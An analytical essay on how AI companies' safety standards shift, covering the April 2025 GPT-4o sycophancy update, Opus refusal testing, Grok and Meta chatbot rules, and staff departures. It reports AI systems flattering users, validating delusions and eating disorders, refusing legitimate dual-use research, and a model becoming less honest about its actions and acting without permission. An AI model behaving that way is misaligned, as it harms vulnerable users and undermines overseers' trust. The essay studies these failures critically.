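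The paper concludes that the change made Opus worse without making it safer. The evidence that it made Opus worse is strong, at least for biologists. The safety claim is less certain, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, which left no room for Opus 4.7 to improve. The test also contains no dangerous requests disguised as routine ones, which a stricter system might catch. The score counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, but these prompts describe legitimate research, and some scientists would want an answer.

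### Causes that tests cannot identify

The change in Opus 4.7 may have come from a filter around the model rather than the model itself. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in much the same way, and Weidener and colleagues suspect that a filter produced many of them. Researchers who test a commercial product usually see only the combined result of model and filter. If a filter did cause the extra refusals, Anthropic could undo them by adjusting it, without retraining the model.

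Most of these studies also test models through the developer interface, which may behave differently from the public app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a racist pseudo-scientific claim. One model refused in all fifteen runs through one interface, but the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time through the developer interface. Refusals appeared in two model families and faded in both within one version cycle, so a study of either interface alone could have missed part of the change.

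Even a perfect measurement of a model's behaviour would not show what people at the company intended. A chatbot that lost its disclaimers after doctors and engineers had argued about them for a month would score the same as one that lost them by accident.

Frequent testing can at least narrow down when a model's behaviour changed. Because AI Watchman ran every two weeks, a journalist or a court could ask OpenAI what it changed in GPT-4.1 between 18 August and 1 September 2025, who approved the change, and whether anyone meant it to affect articles about Israel.

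## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented update is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because it flattered people so much. OpenAI published a detailed account on 2 May, when it had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported on the episode in The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. By then OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, so anyone who had doubted the update had good reason to say so.

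### How the model became more sycophantic

OpenAI combined several changes in the update so that the model would learn more from user feedback, make better use of its memory of earlier conversations, and draw on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

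A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. Now suppose better memory makes the flattery more personal, and users score it 1. The flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.71, and training begins to favour it. Neither adding user feedback nor improving memory would have caused this alone, so an engineer who tested the two changes separately would have approved both.

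OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that staff discovered they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two explanations are compatible, but only OpenAI's describes an interaction between several changes.

The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs data this way before, since the company had been collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on other signs of what users liked. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the users' choices. People involved in the training credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024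 and 2025.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) had covered this method in the Journal two months earlier, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. In a passage quoted in ziyunli's notes, people involved in the training say OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Pressure towards agreeable answers therefore existed before April, and the thumbs reward added to it.

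### The testers' doubts

The candidate that did best with users in the A/B test was called HH internally. OpenAI says only that the users who tried it seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return each day.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that this was "controversial at the time". Some colleagues, used to judging their work by whether it impressed other researchers, asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

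In both accounts, experienced testers had reservations about HH, and the company launched it anyway because users in the trial had responded well. The accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. In the Times account, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

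Both descriptions could be accurate. A team can discuss a problem in a chat channel without recording it as a formal objection, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But it matters a lot which description reached the people who approved the launch. A manager can reasonably discount a complaint about tone, but ignoring a warning about a recognised danger is harder to excuse.

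Sycophancy was a recognised danger. OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in the Model Spec. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of them part of its launch process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this with the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

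The expert testers who had doubts about the update had no test to support their impressions. OpenAI describes the decision as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The Thiokol engineers had faced a similar difficulty before the Challenger launch, when managers wanted data on cold O-rings that nobody had collected. In both cases, the organisation had not measured the danger and then treated the lack of measurements as a weakness in the warning. The comparison is limited because the engineers warned specifically and urgently that the seals might fail, whereas no account describes an OpenAI tester predicting that anyone would come to harm.

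### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI released HH on 24 and 25 April. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The release notes were brief. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes a paragraph from them that begins with a change to when the model saved memories. OpenAI later admitted that the notes lacked detail and that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle.

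Users noticed at once. One jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes an exchange in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and the chatbot wrote affirmations celebrating hunger. OpenAI said the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

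By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw HH, and the next day it began restoring a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI said this version had "more balanced responses". That was probably true compared with HH, but several signs suggest that GG was too flattering as well.

On Friday, the day the HH rollout finished, Altman agreed with a user who complained that ChatGPT had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). HH was only a day old, so "lately" suggests that the complaint also covered earlier versions. On Sunday, in a post quoted by Fortune, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI went back to GG rather than to an older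 version to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The Journal article in To Vima also says that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. None of these sources gives a test score for GG, so they don't show how much more it flattered people than earlier versions had.

Other warnings came before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, died two weeks before HH's release. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Times does not specify which version each person used, and some might have become ill without a chatbot.

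The rollback was therefore an example of a moving baseline. Compared with HH, the March version looked like a return to normal, even though Altman had just criticised that version in public. The complaints that led OpenAI to act were also a poor way to detect milder flattery. Users hated HH because its flattery was absurd, but milder flattery could please most of them and still reinforce the delusions of a few.

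### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates before release, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The company said it had learned how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

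In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this is an improvement depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. The next-day return rate is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did well on it. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2024, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a high return rate is weak evidence that a chatbot is good for its users.

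In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Outside testers mostly judged it safer. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and giving suitable advice, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT found that it responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

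*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT through its website. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded every answer. GPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity, but GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The sample was small, and the graders agreed only moderately.

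The same paper compares tests from mid-August and early October of the versions of both models that OpenAI offers to developers. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as challenging a false belief). By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the version had the same name. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so the testing method probably doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that OpenAI made GPT-5 considerably safer after its launch, at least for developers, and that a later change could undo the improvement, again without a new name.

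### The complaints about GPT-5 and the "Code Orange" memo

Many users disliked GPT-5. They found it colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but soon restored it for paying subscribers because the backlash was so strong. The same month, Altman told journalists that the company would let people use ChatGPT as they wished, but not to the point of accidentally exploiting those in "really fragile mental states" (Fortune, 2025).

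GPT-4o's admirers valued it for more than flattery. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. Nobody knows how many people it helped in this way or how many it harmed, and a company that counted only the harms would also misjudge its effects.

In October 2025 Turley sent all employees a message declaring a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

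Around the same time, OpenAI planned to allow erotica for adults and relaxed some of its limits on ChatGPT's personality. Users could soon choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality. In December, Altman declared a "code red", and Gizmodo reported from a leaked memo that OpenAI was planning more personalisation and a chatbot that would answer a wider range of questions.

The Code Orange message is strong evidence of production pressure, since the head of ChatGPT told the whole company that its safer product was falling short with users. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to grow. The reported goals do not include loosening any rule, and a company can also attract users with a faster or more reliable product. OpenAI had already promised a choice of personalities about six months earlier, in its statement on the April rollback. Offering a warmer style to people who ask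 for it also differs from making everyone's default more flattering, although the people most attached to a flattering chatbot may be the most likely to choose one.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. In this case OpenAI accepted the anger of some loyal, paying customers, though few of them remained by then.

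### Which reading fits

The decision to launch HH looks partly like a deliberate trade-off. The people in charge knew that staff had doubts but went ahead because users liked the product. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI at the time of "optimizing for engagement", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had found as early as 2020 that the company's models sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide.

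But if the people who approved the update thought they were releasing a slightly irritating model, they misjudged the danger rather than accepting it. They may never have learned what Krueger and her colleagues knew in 2020.

Normalization of deviance explains that misjudgement better. A usage measure that had been controversial in 2023 had become routine, and OpenAI gave good scores on it more weight than the opinion of the team responsible for noticing problems of tone. Successive versions had become more sycophantic, apparently without anyone deciding how much flattery was acceptable. Vaughan's theory fits less well in one respect, because it concerns departures from an organisation's earlier standard. OpenAI had only recently written its rule against sycophancy, so its written standard was becoming stricter as its product became more sycophantic.

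The return to GG looks more like a trade-off than the launch of HH does. By then the company had spent a weekend dealing with complaints about sycophancy, and its chief executive had blamed more than one update. The company could have gone back to a version before GG, and according to the Times it had a reason not to. Even so, its leaders may have seen the remaining sycophancy as an annoyance they could soon fix rather than a danger to vulnerable people.

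The third reading, recalibration, does little to explain the launch, because nobody has produced evidence that ChatGPT was flattering people too little. OpenAI's response does show some learning. The company withdrew HH within days, explained its mistake in unusual detail and later released a less sycophantic model. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026 because the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Before April 2025, OpenAI had used tests for deception mainly to track progress, so the promise to let bad behaviour block a launch seems to have had some effect. It is less clear that the company would hold back a model for being too agreeable, a trait that is harder to measure and more popular with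 users.

Internal records could settle much of this. The messages in the Slack channel would show whether the testers described a risk to users or only an unpleasant style, and whether anyone with the authority to stop the launch read them before 24 April. Records could also show what happened when testers objected to earlier updates. If managers had repeatedly overruled them and nothing had gone wrong, the April decision would closely resemble the pattern at NASA. If the testers had usually prevailed, someone must have had a particular reason to overrule them this time.

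OpenAI could also run the same sycophancy test on every version of GPT-4o since May 2024. A steady rise in sycophancy would suggest gradual erosion, whereas a sudden jump with HH would suggest a single faulty update. Records from 28 April would show whether anyone proposed going back further than GG, and what loss of users or performance they expected from doing so.

Some of these records may become public. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reported that in June 2026 the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on how it keeps users engaged and on sycophancy in its models. The eight states that sued in October allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, which it then abused, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that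 no system is perfect and that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry. To prove intent, the states would need evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew when they chose HH and later GG.

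## Staff accounts and leaked rules

Former staff and internal documents describe decisions at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and at Meta, whose chatbots run on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Several people who resigned from OpenAI have also publicly explained why they left. The reliability of staff accounts depends on what each person saw firsthand, when they described it and what they stood to gain.

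### How xAI loosened Grok's limits on sexual content

In early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in a Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, that xAI had relaxed its rules on sexual material to make Grok more popular. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Elon Musk's social network. Some sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

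xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's training data, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. Two people said this had changed by summer 2025. One, who worked on the image generator, said colleagues had approved labelling AI-made nudes, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. Two people said that Musk championed a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok, in one meeting after another.

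Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. According to two people, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. In December xAI added its image editor to X, so anyone with an account could alter photographs of real people. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

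Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and that it refused illegal requests. His denial doesn't contradict the estimate, because an image can be sexualised without showing a naked person. Neither xAI nor X answered the Post's detailed questions.

xAI restricted image generation to paying users, and X announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever the law forbids them. The Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations, and xAI advertised new safety jobs. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher, told PBS that the company seemed to be adding safeguards gradually under public and regulatory pressure.

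The documents are the strongest part of this evidence. The Post obtained a waiver that asked staff to accept exposure to disturbing sexual content. It also obtained the instructions for Ani, a flirtatious companion chatbot, which told Ani to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Writing such an instruction is a deliberate choice, not the result of gradual drift.

The accounts therefore mostly describe a deliberate trade-off. xAI loosened a stricter practice while Musk was pressing for growth, despite warnings. But a former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. If so, Musk may have regarded the change as a recalibration, but no one has reported evidence that the old limits were too strict.

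There was also some structural secrecy. Two people said X's safety staff had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact, so some warnings may never have reached the people who built the image editor.

### Meta's approved rule

In August 2025 Reuters revealed parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages. It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters report, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had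 approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to share the new version. Reuters had also found a passage that let the chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that Meta had used the guidelines internally and corrected them only when the press exposed them.

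Meta staff wrote the permission and drew a line at age 13, and several departments approved the result, so the rule was not an unnoticed drift. Error is a less convincing explanation for several related examples with an age limit than for a single bad sentence, which an approver may well have missed in 200 pages. The leak also doesn't show that Meta's standards had weakened, because no earlier, stricter version has come out, and Meta may have started with a bad rule.

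### What the court documents added

New Mexico's attorney general is suing Meta for failing to protect children from sexual exploitation on its platforms. In January 2026 the state published internal emails and messages it obtained through the case. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes an argument from around the time Meta launched its companion chatbots in early 2024.

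Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that January that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. In another email, Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers.

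According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and "non-censorship". In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents, and pointed out that even these showed Zuckerberg wanting limits. According to one message, he thought chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers or pose as minors in romantic conversations with adults. The filing contained nothing Zuckerberg had written, only colleagues' reports of his views. Those reports may be inaccurate, because a manager who wants to end an argument has a reason to say the boss has already decided.

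Even so, these messages are better evidence than later interviews, because those involved wrote them before the scandal. They show that senior staff warned of the danger, and they record a reason for adopting looser rules than staff had proposed. Both are what one would expect from a deliberate trade-off. Meta could address the charge that the evidence is selective by releasing the rest of the discussion.

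At the trial in February, the state presented internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. The failure rate in ordinary conversations may differ. In January, Meta had suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

### The reasons people gave for leaving OpenAI

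The people who resigned objected to different things, though news reports often group their departures together as a safety "exodus". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, came closest to describing gradual erosion. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that over the past years safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month.

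William Saunders, another safety researcher who left in 2024, said he had not wanted to end up working for the "Titanic of AI". He was judging where the company was heading, not describing a particular safeguard. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. His figure suggests that OpenAI lost a lot of expertise, but it doesn't show what each person thought.

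Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, when it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies. In a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next, she wrote that she does not consider advertising immoral and that it can help pay for wide access. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly, place them below answers and keep them from influencing those answers. Hitzig expected the first version of the advertisements to comply but worried that later versions would not, because advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules".

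Hitzig was therefore predicting erosion rather than reporting it. She also wrote that OpenAI's principles on engagement might already be eroding, but she based this on published reports that the company optimised for daily users, so her account does not independently confirm those reports.

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over a single decision, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that she expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team. A spokesperson replied that the agreement made the company's limits clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons".

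OpenAI later corrected descriptions of her as its robotics chief, saying she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). The correction doesn't address her complaint, but it is relevant to how much of the Pentagon negotiations she would have seen.

In the week that Hitzig resigned, xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba posted what Tech Brew (2026) called "amicable-sounding farewells". Former employees blamed such exits partly on xAI's lack of safety standards, while Musk attributed some to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. We can't infer Wu's and Ba's own reasons from either explanation.

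### Safety and ethics posts at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

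The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken over these subjects.

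Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view. If so, the change could increase structural secrecy, since two groups might each miss a danger that involves both hacking and biology. But Jain still oversees all of them, and specialists who sit with the researchers may notice problems sooner. To tell which effect is stronger, an outsider would need to know what information reaches Jain and whether she can stop a release.

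Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, also left in July, after less than a year. A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement (*OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*). OpenAI said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team". Bakalar declined to comment, so her departure is not testimony for or against the company. She had told a recent conference that an AI developer should never have just one person as its "moral centre", which is close to OpenAI's own position.

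OpenAI had already disbanded its Mission Alignment team earlier in the year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* observes that any one of these changes could easily be normal turnover. Together they could weaken the company's safeguards without anyone deciding to. However, OpenAI still cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds that September, so a company's organisation chart is a poor measure of how strictly it applies its rules.

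### Interviews with people who do this work

Researchers have interviewed many people who did not resign. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, averaging 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, averaging about 200. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work less priority than other AI development.

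These accounts broadly agree that this work has a low priority, but they don't describe that priority falling. In several respects, Deng and colleagues found the opposite of erosion. Before 2023, staff often tested for unfair results only when one enthusiast insisted or after a public embarrassment. Later studies describe dedicated jobs, regular procedures and internal audits. In one study, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

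Many participants worked on fairness or documentation in fields such as finance and health care, and may never have helped decide whether to release a chatbot. More procedures can also be a form of decoupling, and some practitioners worried that their documentation was becoming an exercise in compliance. Several reviewers work for Microsoft, so they also have an interest in how the industry appears.

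A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, should be more relevant. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report. Participants don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes companies hard to compare. Staff with a complaint may also be more likely to take part.

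### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a company are often more critical than those who remain, and critics have more reason to talk to a journalist. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 100 think it is careless about safety. Over a year, 30 of these critics leave and 15 of them speak publicly, while 90 other employees leave and two of them publicly defend the company. Most of the public accounts are then negative, although only one employee in ten was critical. The number of critical former employees is therefore a poor measure of opinion inside a company.

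Employees who stay may keep quiet because they like their colleagues, hold shares or hope to change things from within. Until May 2024, OpenAI let departing employees keep their vested shares only if they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. It has since removed the policy, according to The Information. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

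Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that another company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

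In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), whistleblowing harmed people's careers in 43–57% of cases, and only 13% reported anonymously. Someone who accepts that risk probably believes what they are saying, though they may be wrong about why a manager overruled them.

In all six cases of named technology whistleblowers that AIWI examined, the whistleblowers had tried internal channels before going outside the company. An internal complaint gives managers notice of a problem, so it is evidence of what they knew. Cases that a company resolves internally seldom become public, so a collection of famous whistleblowers will make internal channels look less effective than they are.

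New Mexico has asked the court to appoint a child safety monitor who could receive confidential reports from Meta's employees and investigate its internal systems (Fortune, 2026). The monitor could hear from employees unwilling to resign or call a journalist. Meta objected that the state's proposals would infringe parents' rights and stifle free expression.

Memory can also distort accounts given after a scandal, because people may remember their earlier doubts as clearer than they were and forget the warnings that came to nothing. The former xAI employees who told the Post that their concerns had been justified already knew about the scandal. Business Insider's interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers avoid this problem because they appeared in September 2025, three months before the image editor reached X. Twelve of the workers described being exposed to large amounts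 of explicit material, including users' requests for sexual images of children, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025).

### When several accounts agree

Agreement between witnesses adds evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a former employee of a company that ignored safety warnings would say so 80% of the time, while a former employee of a more careful company would make the same accusation 40% of the time, perhaps out of resentment. One accusation then doubles the odds that the company ignored warnings (0.8 ÷ 0.4), and three independent accusations multiply the odds by eight. If all three people heard the story from the same colleague, their accusations together might only double the odds.

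In September 2026 The Information cited two more former xAI employees, who said that more than half of Grok's traffic involved sexual or other adult content, according to Herald Business. Many of the sources are anonymous, so nobody outside the newsrooms can tell how many spoke to more than one publication. But the accounts come from people in different jobs, including image labelling, audio training and safety work at X, and the waiver and Ani's instructions support what they said. The evidence that xAI knowingly embraced sexual content is therefore strong, even if some of the sources are the same people.

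The evidence that OpenAI's standards have eroded gradually is weaker. Leike described a decline over several years, but Hitzig feared a future one and Kalinowski objected to a hurried decision. The New York Times' interviews about ChatGPT support the claim that usage measures gained influence, and Hitzig's essay partly repeats such reporting. Better evidence would come from people who worked on the same safeguard through several updates and could say what they compared each update with and who approved it.

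## The record of social media companies

Social media companies have made frequent small changes to their products for about twenty years, and whistleblowers and courts have made public far more of their internal arguments than outsiders have seen from AI companies. The largest leak came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), who shared more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, reproduces hundreds of pages of them by topic. In some of the documents, staff discuss the same ranking formula over several years, evidence of a kind that most accounts of OpenAI lack.

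### What trust and safety teams do

A platform's trust and safety team, which Facebook calls "integrity", usually deals with harmful material. Policy staff write the rules on matters such as threats, nudity and fraud. Moderators, many of them contractors, review posts that users or software have flagged. Engineers build the software, investigators look for organised scams and foreign influence operations, and other staff handle appeals. Data scientists estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content.

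These teams rarely control the product. At Facebook, other engineers chose what the News Feed (the scrolling page of posts) would reward, and the integrity team tried to limit the damage, partly by "demoting" bad posts so that fewer people saw them. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the average post had a ranking score of a few hundred and that a demotion could cut a bad post's score in half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed, so demotion had stopped working for those posts even though nobody had weakened the rule.

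### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that the News Feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and relatives. Mosseri (2018) warned publishers in *Bringing People Closer Together* that they might lose traffic. Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people, and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

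Falling engagement also motivated the company. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company responded with a system that gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post with 1,000 likes would score 1,000, while a post with 40 significant comments would score 1,200, even if the commenters were insulting each other.

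In tests that August, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook for the tone of its posts, and Facebook's spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Still, Facebook's own data scientists called the problem "an increasing liability".

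In 2017 Facebook began giving every emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like when ranking posts, while telling the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions only "a little more than likes". It cut the weight to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed cutting the weight of some reactions, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it reduced the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and according to one internal document their activity on Facebook did not change.

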